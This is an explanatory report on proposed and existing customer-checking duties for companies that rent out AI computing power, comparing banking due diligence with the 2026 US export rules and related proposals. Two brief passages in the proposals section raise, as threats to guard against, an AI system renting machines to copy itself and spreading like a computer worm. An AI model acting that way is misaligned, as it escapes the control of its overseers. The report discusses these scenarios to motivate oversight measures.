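# What enhanced due diligence would require of high-compute cloud customers

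## Enhanced due diligence in banking and its proposed use for AI compute

Enhanced due diligence is the closer examination that banks give to customers who carry a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. In the 2020s, policymakers and researchers began to propose something similar for companies that rent out computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. The most capable AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which many developers rent from these compute providers. Under the proposals, a provider would have to find out who its largest customers are, who owns them and what they plan to do with the compute, and then monitor whether their use fits the plan. Most of these duties do not yet exist in law.

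### How banks layer their checks

Banks and their regulators use three overlapping terms. Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, both before and while serving them. Customer due diligence is the regulators' broader term, which also covers the reason for the relationship. Enhanced due diligence means additional checks on customers the bank judges to be higher risk.

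The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its Recommendations are not directly binding, but member countries write them into national law. In the United States, the corresponding duties are mainly in the Bank Secrecy Act and its amendments.

In ordinary due diligence, as described in FATF (2012), a bank first identifies the customer and verifies their identity using reliable, independent documents or data. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank then establishes what the account is for. Throughout the relationship, it checks transactions against its information about the customer and keeps that information up to date. A bank that cannot complete the opening checks should turn the customer away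 and consider telling the authorities.

Applying the deepest checks to every customer would cost too much. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Regulators therefore expect a risk-based approach, in which the bank estimates each customer's risk based on factors such as its country, ownership structure and requested services, and sets the depth of its checks to match. In February 2025 FATF revised its standards to emphasize proportionality, and it now requires countries to allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is low.

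A neighbourhood bakery might show its registration papers, its owner's passport and an estimate of monthly takings. A holding company with stand-in directors and large transfers from abroad would face the enhanced level, for which the FATF standards list these measures:

- The bank gathers more information about the customer, and updates its records on the customer and the beneficial owner more often.
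- It asks for more detail on the purpose of the relationship, and for the reasons behind particular transactions.
- It finds out where the customer's funds, or its wealth as a whole, came from.
- A senior manager has to approve the relationship, or its continuation.
- Staff monitor the account more closely, with more frequent controls and a search for patterns that need explaining.
- The customer makes its first payment from an account in its own name at another bank with similar standards.

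Of these measures, only closer monitoring is a general requirement. The others are examples from which a bank chooses according to the risk, although FATF makes some of them compulsory for particular groups, such as foreign heads of state and other senior foreign officials. A proposal to apply enhanced due diligence to AI compute is therefore vague unless it specifies which measures it would require.

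Some due diligence checks would serve a different purpose for AI compute than they do in banking. A bank asks about the source of funds because the money may be the proceeds of crime, while a compute provider would ask because an unexplained backer may be the real customer.

### How AI computing power is rented

Developers train and run advanced models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of AI chips. They often rent this computing power because building a data center requires a large upfront investment, and a company that runs many can run each more cheaply, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Customers access the machines over a network and bring their own software and data, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service. Providers usually bill by the chip hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

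The largest cloud customers reserve capacity long in advance, whereas small ones can rent a few chips for an afternoon. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly gets most of its computing power through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports, citing a company filing, that such commitments brought in 98% of revenue at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, in the quarter to 30 September 2026.

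Compute providers come in several kinds. General cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, rent out AI chips alongside ordinary storage and servers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these four and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta rent out part of it. Specialist AI clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips. Data center operators supply the building, electricity and cooling, and sometimes the machines. Intermediaries rent or buy computing power and pass it on to others.

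One company can have several of these roles. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents computing power from specialist clouds and rents it out to its own customers. Meta has huge data centers of its own but also has cloud contracts with Google and CoreWeave. The company that signs a contract may therefore differ from the end user, the person or organisation that runs work on the chips.

A few buyers dominate the top of this market. In the September 2026 quarter, two customers supplied 30% and 24% of CoreWeave's revenue, and one customer supplied 33% of Nebius's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) totals the signed AI compute contracts its tracker has found and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI, $671.5 billion to Anthropic and $70.9 billion to Microsoft, the third-largest buyer.

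This concentration is mostly due to cost. Few organisations can pay to develop a frontier model, and those that can are booking computing power for years of expected growth. Because the bookings cover future use, the contract figures overstate how much of the world's computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use now. The tracker also counts contracts at face value, even when the sum is only an upper limit, and it omits undisclosed agreements. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that much of the world's AI computing power still lay outside the leading laboratories, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's holdings were growing faster than the total. The concentration is clearest among very large contracts, which are the ones relevant to this report. Here, a high-compute customer is one that rents enough AI computing power to fall in the upper tier of a checking scheme.

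### Three aims that call for different facts

People who want providers to check such customers have different aims. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, traced the American effort to three problems: foreign hackers who work from rented US servers, Chinese companies that get around chip export controls, and the wider dangers of advanced AI models. A fact about a customer that resolves one of these concerns can be almost useless for another.

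US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, but a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one elsewhere. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 comment in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The arrangement became known only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

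A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets renting through third countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to circumvent existing restrictions. The rule covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to or for certain companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whether a company is one of these depends on where it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters.

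For this aim, a provider has to know who owns the customer, up to its ultimate parent, and roughly how much computing power the customer gets. What the customer computes matters far less. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is a concern even if it uses the computing power only to forecast the weather.

Egan and Heim are also concerned about future models that could, for example, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or help people without expertise design biological weapons. Governments would like to know that someone is training such a model before it is finished. Nationality is a poor filter because some of the training runs that matter most happen at famous American laboratories, whose ownership is well known and raises no export-control questions. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers at this scale too, not only on the foreign ones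 that US policy then covered.

The facts that matter are whether a customer's work is AI training, how much computation it uses, and what safety tests and security measures accompany it. Providers can see some of the computation use but, as Allison and Triolo point out, would probably have to rely on customers' own reports about the tests and security measures.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that only verified and approved users should get the computing power needed to train frontier models, so that governments could pause such training altogether. Such a scheme would need information about customers before training starts, while one that only informs the government could collect it somewhat later.

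Catching misuse, the oldest of the three concerns, has little to do with large models. After the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. An investigator of such an attack needs to trace an account to a real person, often after the event, and needs some evidence of what that person did with the machines. A company's registration papers provide little of this information.

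The amount of computing power a customer uses is also a poor guide to misuse. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss some existing models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons but don't need much computing power. Enhanced checks on the biggest customers would therefore address only part of the problem.

The compute provider is also one step removed from the person who does the harm. The educational organisation BlueDot Impact distinguishes checks by cloud companies on AI developers from checks by AI developers on their own users. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is the developer's customer. The compute provider sees only that the developer's chips are busy, as they also are during ordinary use.

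### Where the comparison with banking gives way

The upper tier holds few customers. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a small number of US providers, though they thought the number would grow as training runs got larger. A large bank, by contrast, has millions of account holders and cannot know most of them, so it relies on standard forms and on software that compares each account with similar ones. Heim and colleagues add that far fewer companies can supply this much computing power than can run a bank.

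Because there are so few high-compute customers, a provider can afford to assign people to check each one thoroughly. The expense is tiny compared with a contract worth billions. But having so few customers makes bank-style statistical monitoring less effective, because there are hardly any similar customers to help judge whether one is unusual. It also puts the provider in an awkward position, since a company that gets 30% of its revenue from one customer has much more to lose from finding a problem with that customer than a bank has from closing an account.

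A provider is likely to know a good deal about a customer of this size before any regulator requires it to ask. The comment in Issues in Science and Technology, which supports new duties, accepts that providers probably collect some information on their largest customers, but calls this "informal awareness" and judges it insufficient without structured verification and reporting. That objection is reasonable, but whether a given duty improves on informal awareness depends on whether it gives the provider a new fact, firmly establishes one the provider had only assumed, or gets a known fact to someone with the power to act on it. The answer may differ between duties concerning ownership and those concerning purpose.

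Banks see their customers' payments, whereas cloud providers see their customers' machine use. A payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a date, and in money laundering the payment is itself part of the crime. Often a second bank handles the other end of the payment and has its own duty to check. A provider's records cover chips, hours, electricity and network traffic, and they include no counterparty. If a customer runs 10,000 chips continuously for ninety days, the provider can bill for 21.6 million chip hours, but that total could come from either training a new model or serving an existing one to many users.

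The literature has shifted on how much more the records could show. In 2023 Egan and Heim warned that providers would find a customer's stated use hard to verify, because training and serving a model both take intensive computing and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. They suggested starting with the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked. Five months later Heim and colleagues, including Egan, thought that providers could likely tell training from serving and measure the computation each consumed. They still saw no way to establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

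Cloud providers have one advantage over banks, because they can cut off a customer's access at any point during the contract. The rented hardware stays in the provider's building, whereas money that has left an account is hard to recover, as is a chip that has left the country.

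## What existing rules and proposals would require

Two US export rules issued in 2026 require companies to find out who will use AI chips remotely. Both do so as part of chip export licensing, and their checks mostly concern headquarters, ownership and military ties. Proposals contain fuller lists of what a compute provider should ask its customers. The main proposals are Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, a cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, and a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year.

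### Proposals aimed at large training runs

Egan and Heim would apply their checks to customers above a threshold of total computation. They suggested initially setting it at roughly the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, both leading models in 2023. Providers could work out a customer's total from the chip hours they bill, without seeing the customer's code or data. Contracts often state in advance how much computing power a customer is buying. If a customer bought more over time, the provider would keep a running total and begin the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

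The provider would then collect much the same information that a bank collects about a company: its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, articles of association and tax number, plus the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would record full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. A beneficial owner here is anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, a definition that Egan and Heim took from a US Treasury rule. The provider would check all this against government registries in the United States and abroad.

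The customer would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing power. If it planned to sublet any, the provider would look into the subtenants. The provider would then watch for purchases too large for the stated project and for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training when the customer had described only running a finished model.

Reports to the government would cover only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim suggested several possible warning signs. A customer might appear on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. Its owners, directors or internet addresses might be in a country of concern, or it might exchange large amounts of data with one. The source of its funding might be unclear. It might request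 far more computing power than developers typically use for the leading models at the time. This last sign could flag a well-known laboratory simply for attempting a larger model.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to try to stay below the threshold. After the United States required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began splitting them across accounts and days. An AI developer might likewise split a project among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information about customers, although they noted that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They also wanted providers to make sure each customer was a real legal entity, so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent machines to copy itself.

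Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, which would keep records, verify certain properties of a customer's work and enforce the rules by restricting access. For example, a provider might refuse to serve a developer that lacked a required licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. The scheme would also apply when a company runs AI models in its own data centers, so that a company such as Google, which is both a compute provider and a leading developer, could not avoid the checks by classifying its use as internal.

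California nearly enacted some of these duties in Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill was mainly about AI developers, but one clause applied to companies that operate "computing clusters", defined as sets of machines with fast network connections and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

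The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer used computing power on this scale again, the operator would have had to repeat the assessment and validate the customer's information. It would also have had to log the internet addresses and times of access, keep its records for seven years, and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. It would have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

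The clause applied to foreign and domestic customers alike, unlike the federal cloud proposal of the same year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, a frontier AI law that Newsom signed in 2025, has no equivalent clause on checking cluster customers.

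### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

The federal proposal grew out of concern about hackers, so it would have applied far beyond AI. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which later issued the 2026 remote access rule. The proposal would have covered every US company that offers infrastructure as a service, including US resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. It set no minimum customer size and included free trials.

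Each provider would have written a "customer identification program", a document describing how it collects, verifies and stores information about its customers. At a minimum, it would have collected:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account.

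Commerce left out national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and unduly burdensome to verify. Providers would have had to collect the basic data from every customer to determine which were foreign, but to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Like Egan and Heim, Commerce defined a beneficial owner as someone who has substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership interests.

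A provider could choose its own verification methods as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program had to state when it would refuse to open an account, how long a customer could use an account while checks continued, and when it would close the account if the checks failed. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

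Foreign resellers would have needed similar programs. If a US provider received evidence that a reseller lacked such a program or was not following it, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Each year, the provider would have had to certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its program and updated it for new services and threats. The certification would also have stated how often the provider could not verify a foreign customer and how often it refused to open an account. These figures would not have given Commerce the names of ordinary customers.

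Commerce would have received customers' names through a separate report on AI training. A provider would have had to file one if it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's basic identifying data and the existence of the training run, and Commerce asked the public what else to require in it. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later rules. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster much like the one California later described.

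Commerce estimated the rule's annualized cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the low estimate, it assumed about 25 providers and no domestic resellers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though it thought the rule would probably not affect most of them. Even the high estimate averages about $93,000 a year for each of the 1,837 companies.

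Commerce expected an employee to take 20 minutes on average to identify and verify each customer and keep the required records. This is equivalent to the basic check a bank makes when opening an account. Apart from the report on foreign training, the proposal did not require cloud providers to examine customers more closely if they rented thousands of chips.

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. That order was the basis for the training report and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks are based on the order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

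### Checks attached to chip licences

For years, export controls covered chips but not the service of renting them out. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which the export regulations call Country Group D:5, include China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement applies even if the company itself is elsewhere.

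In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from the United States to users in China or Macau, and added know-your-customer conditions (Federal Register, 2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would deny these licence applications. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions, several of which concern people who will use the chips over a network.

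The exporter must obtain a description of the chip recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. The procedures are meant to prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, weapons programs and parties on US restricted lists. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text does not list any facts the recipient must collect or documents it must check.

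The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. This duty is more concrete than describing procedures because it gives the government the names of particular end users before the chips leave the United States.

If the recipient is itself a cloud company, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not give barred parties remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. It must also verify that the recipient will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers a model learns in training) to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The exporter also describes the physical security at the site.

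Legal responsibility for meeting these requirements falls first on the exporter, typically the chip company, which depends on the recipient for most of the information. BIS said it would routinely verify the certifications. It expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one.

### The November 2026 remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends the headquarters test from companies that buy chips to companies that rent them. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to or for companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The same applies to anyone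 who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

The requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in a U.S. data center. BIS says it is targeting overseas data centers, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not end it.

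**The threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export controls. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a newer B200 about 4,500 trillion. The conversion is then:

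- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 chips exceed the limit.

A cluster of 758 H200s fits in 95 standard eight-chip servers, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need more than two years to reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. California's definition of a computing cluster required about 67 times as much capacity as the federal limit, measured in 8-bit operations.

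Egan and Heim's threshold counts the total computation over a whole project, so a customer can reach it slowly with a few chips or quickly with many. The export limit is set in TPP, which measures how much capacity is available at one time. A company that rents 800 H200s for a week is above that limit, even though it does very little computing in that time.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centers whose networks allow them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Spreading a customer's computing over several sites therefore won't necessarily keep an operator below the limit. If a company from China rents 400 H200s at each of two sites linked this way, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, but the combined total of about 12.7 million exceeds the limit.

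BIS is less clear about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. One passage refers to computing power for "companies" and another to computing power for "an entity". A data center serving ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H200s each would need a licence if the limit applies to the combined total, but not if it applies to each customer. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments, and advises operators to consider whether to keep the computing power for these customers separate from the rest.

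Besides applying the headquarters test, BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This involves more than finding out where a customer's parent is based. A London company with a 30% shareholder in Shanghai may not have a Chinese parent, but a provider would still have to identify the shareholder and consider whether it controls the company.

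BIS gives no percentage in its summary of this duty, whereas the 2024 proposal had a 25% test. BIS also does not explain in the summary what makes due diligence "robust", for example whether a provider may rely on the customer's own statement about its shareholders.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on the customer's purpose rather than on ownership and scale. A Chinese retailer could rent far more than 12,000,000 TPP to recommend products, but would need a licensed provider if it used the same chips to train a general-purpose language model. Applying the exemption therefore requires someone to know how the customer is using the chips.

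US export regulations treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can itself require a licence. A data center that installs chips for a European bank and rents them to a company from China a year later might therefore need a licence, even though no chip crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, responsible for obtaining any required licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if that company had no part in the original export. The control also covers US-origin chips in servers made abroad, because companies cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content.

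A provider therefore has to keep checking after the chips arrive to notice when a new tenant or an existing tenant's expansion takes the supply above the limit.

**Existing customers.** Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to the listed companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that depends on a steady supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier such arrangements.

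Much of the pressure to investigate customers comes from the legal meaning of "knowledge". The 2024 cloud proposal defined the term in a way that Commerce described as similar to the definition in the export regulations. Under the proposal, a person has knowledge of a fact if they are sure of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more.

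Suppose a newly registered company in Singapore orders 2,000 chips, has no visible business and pays from an account in Shenzhen. A provider that decides not to ask who owns the company may still have "knowledge" of the answer. It would be in a stronger position if it had made reasonable inquiries and been skilfully deceived. The standard therefore gives providers a reason to ask questions and keep records of the answers, but it does not specify which questions are enough.

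Chip sellers face the same pressure, because they also need to consider who will eventually use their products. Two days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce issued the rule, a 132-page document, without the usual advance notice and consultation. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing customers, and could change the details afterwards.

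The rule also separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if certain reports are filed with the government. An operator in Malaysia may therefore have to establish whether its own parent is American and whether any of its customers' parents are Chinese.

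### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over chip rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate must also pass it before it can become law. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, possibly including rentals of chips located in the United States, instead of working through exports and transfers of hardware. The bill would leave customer checks to later regulations.

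Three broader proposals on frontier AI were also before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers are directed at AI models and their developers, not at companies that rent out computing power.

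### The duties side by side

The proposals aimed at large training runs require the most information about purpose and use. The export rules deal more with corporate parents and who may have access, and they are strictest for customers in a prohibited group.

| | Egan and Heim | 2024 proposed cloud rule | California's SB 1047 | January 2026 licence conditions | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
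| **Status** | Research proposal | Proposal; no final rule by January 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In effect from 15 January 2026 | In effect from 19 November 2026 |
| **Customers covered** | Those above a training-compute threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Those using enough compute to train a covered model | Remote users of certain chips exported to China or Macau | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, above 12,000,000 TPP |
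| **Verified identity** | Company documents and personal details, checked against registries | Name, address, payment, contact details and IP addresses; verification of foreign customers | Identity, payment and contact details | Description of the chip recipient's KYC procedures | "Robust due diligence" on customers |
| **Beneficial ownership** | Substantial control or at least 25% | Substantial control or at least 25% | No separate duty | Headquarters and ultimate parent of remote users | Headquarters, ultimate parent, and direct or indirect ownership or control |
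| **Declared purpose** | General description of planned use | No general duty | Business purpose, and any intention to train a covered model | Confirmation of no military or weapons use | Relevant to the recommender exception |
| **Ongoing monitoring** | Contract growth and broad patterns of use | Procedures for detecting malicious cyber activity | Log of IP addresses and access times | Recipient must prevent access by barred users | Watch for changes of customer or use that require a licence |
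| **Periodic re-verification** | When contracts or use change | Annual review of the program; checks on new beneficial owners | Before each repeated use at this scale | No fixed schedule | New licence when a change of use crosses the limit |
| **Reporting to regulators** | Customers matching a high-risk profile | Annual certification; foreign training of large models | Records to the Attorney General on request | List of certain remote users | Information in licence applications |
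| **Refusal or termination** | Denial of access to entities of concern | Refusal or closure after failed checks; non-compliant resellers dropped within 30 days | Ability to carry out a full shutdown | No remote access for barred parties | No supply above the limit without a required licence |

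## What a large cloud contract already reveals

How much a compute provider learns about a customer during a sale depends on the size of the order and how the customer buys.

### From first sales contact to running machines

Suppose an AI developer wants to rent 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips for three years. Those chips total 144 million TPP, twelve times the limit in the 2026 remote access rule. At an assumed price of $4 per chip hour, the contract would be worth about $420 million.

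The sales team first asks which chips the customer wants, how many, from what date and in which region. It also has to ask what they are for, because training a large model takes thousands of chips on one fast network, while a developer that serves a finished model may prefer smaller sites close to its users. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company tailors each customer's system to its choice of chips, its use case and its business goals. The provider therefore hears roughly what the customer says it plans to do with the chips before anyone has looked at the customer's documents. That description has to be detailed enough to design a cluster, but it doesn't have to cover what the model will be able to do or who will use it.

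The finance department wants to know whether the customer can pay. CoreWeave finances most of its equipment with debt backed by its customer contracts, and it would still owe its lenders if a customer defaulted. *Wiki/Primary documents* reproduces a filing in which the company warned investors that young and private companies may be more likely to become insolvent. The filing gave the example of OpenAI, which had agreed in March 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. A provider in this position has good reason to ask for accounts, the names of major investors and perhaps a guarantee from a parent company. The answers reveal part of the ownership structure, but only as much as the finance department needs to identify someone who will pay.

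Lawyers or compliance staff compare the customer's name with government lists. US companies may not serve a sanctioned customer, however small the order. A match can stop the sale, but the absence of one shows only that the government has not listed that name.

A large cloud contract records the legal entity, the people who sign for it, the type and number of chips, the location, the start date, the term and the price. Most CoreWeave customers sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for a specified capacity whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025, these contracts averaged about five years, and CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver. A provider therefore knows a customer's planned capacity years before the customer runs anything on it.

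Large customers may also pay part of the price in advance. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, puts CoreWeave's advances at $2.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with $9 billion more in prepayments expected. A payment shows the provider which bank and account holder the money came from. A 15% deposit from the developer in the example would be $63 million, and the provider's finance staff would probably notice if an unrelated company had sent it.

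Once the machines are ready, engineers from the provider and the customer set up storage, network connections and user accounts together, and the customer names the people who will administer the system. If the provider's engineers help restart a stalled training run, they learn that the customer is training a model. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, a software service that developers use to track their training experiments. A CoreWeave customer that uses it stores a detailed history of its model development with a CoreWeave subsidiary, although CoreWeave's staff are not necessarily free to read it.

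During operation, the provider's software records how the chips, network and storage behave. CoreWeave's software also logs access and activity. These records give some indication of the kind of work a customer is running.

A cloud customer's bill may not show how much computing the customer used. Heim and Egan argued in their 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that checks based on computing use need not reduce privacy, because providers already collect usage information for billing. That is true when customers pay for what they use. Under a take-or-pay contract, however, the provider would bill the developer for 2.88 million chip hours in a 30-day month even if all 4,000 chips sat idle. The provider would have to check its machine records to find out how much computing took place.

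The purpose the customer gave the sales team can also go out of date. CoreWeave advertises that customers can switch capacity between training and running models as their needs change. A developer might rent chips to serve an existing model and use them a year later to train a new one. The provider's engineers might notice, but the sales file might still list the original purpose.

### What investors and lenders find out

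Some of this information reaches people outside the two companies. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, though not to name the customer. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*, reported from CoreWeave's filing to list its shares that a single customer had supplied more than half of its $1.9 billion in revenue. At the start of 2025, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 85% of its backlog of future work, but by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%.

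Disclosure of this kind covers only the largest customers. The developer with 4,000 chips would pay about $35 million a quarter, or roughly 1% of the $3.66 billion CoreWeave took in in the third quarter of 2026. Investors would probably never hear of that developer. Providers that have not sold shares or bonds to the public may publish nothing about their customers.

Lenders see customer contracts in more detail because they depend on them for repayment. Since the remote access rule appeared in November 2026, some have begun to ask about export licences as well as credit. According to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny of Asia AI data* (2026), a Reuters story, lenders including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank have asked Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company, whether it can legally bring the chips into Indonesia and use them to provide computing power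 remotely. Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not yet drawn on it.

Lenders are also asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian AI cloud company, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that is meant to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The answer may depend on what Xiaohongshu plans to run there, because the rule exempts recommender systems.

Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to show a US licence before they can draw money to buy chips. Data center operators may ask their customers to identify who will use the computing power, report changes in ownership or use, and help with licence applications. These requests resemble several duties that regulators have proposed, but a private contract would impose them.

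Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase have gone further in at least one case. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the two banks had added terms on US export controls and the Entity List to a possible loan for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company. The loan could grow to $6.6 billion, and the banks might be able to declare a default if Bridge broke the rules. Bridge had previously sold capacity in Malaysia to Megaspeed, which the US government is investigating over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In February, Bridge told its lenders in a memo that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer.

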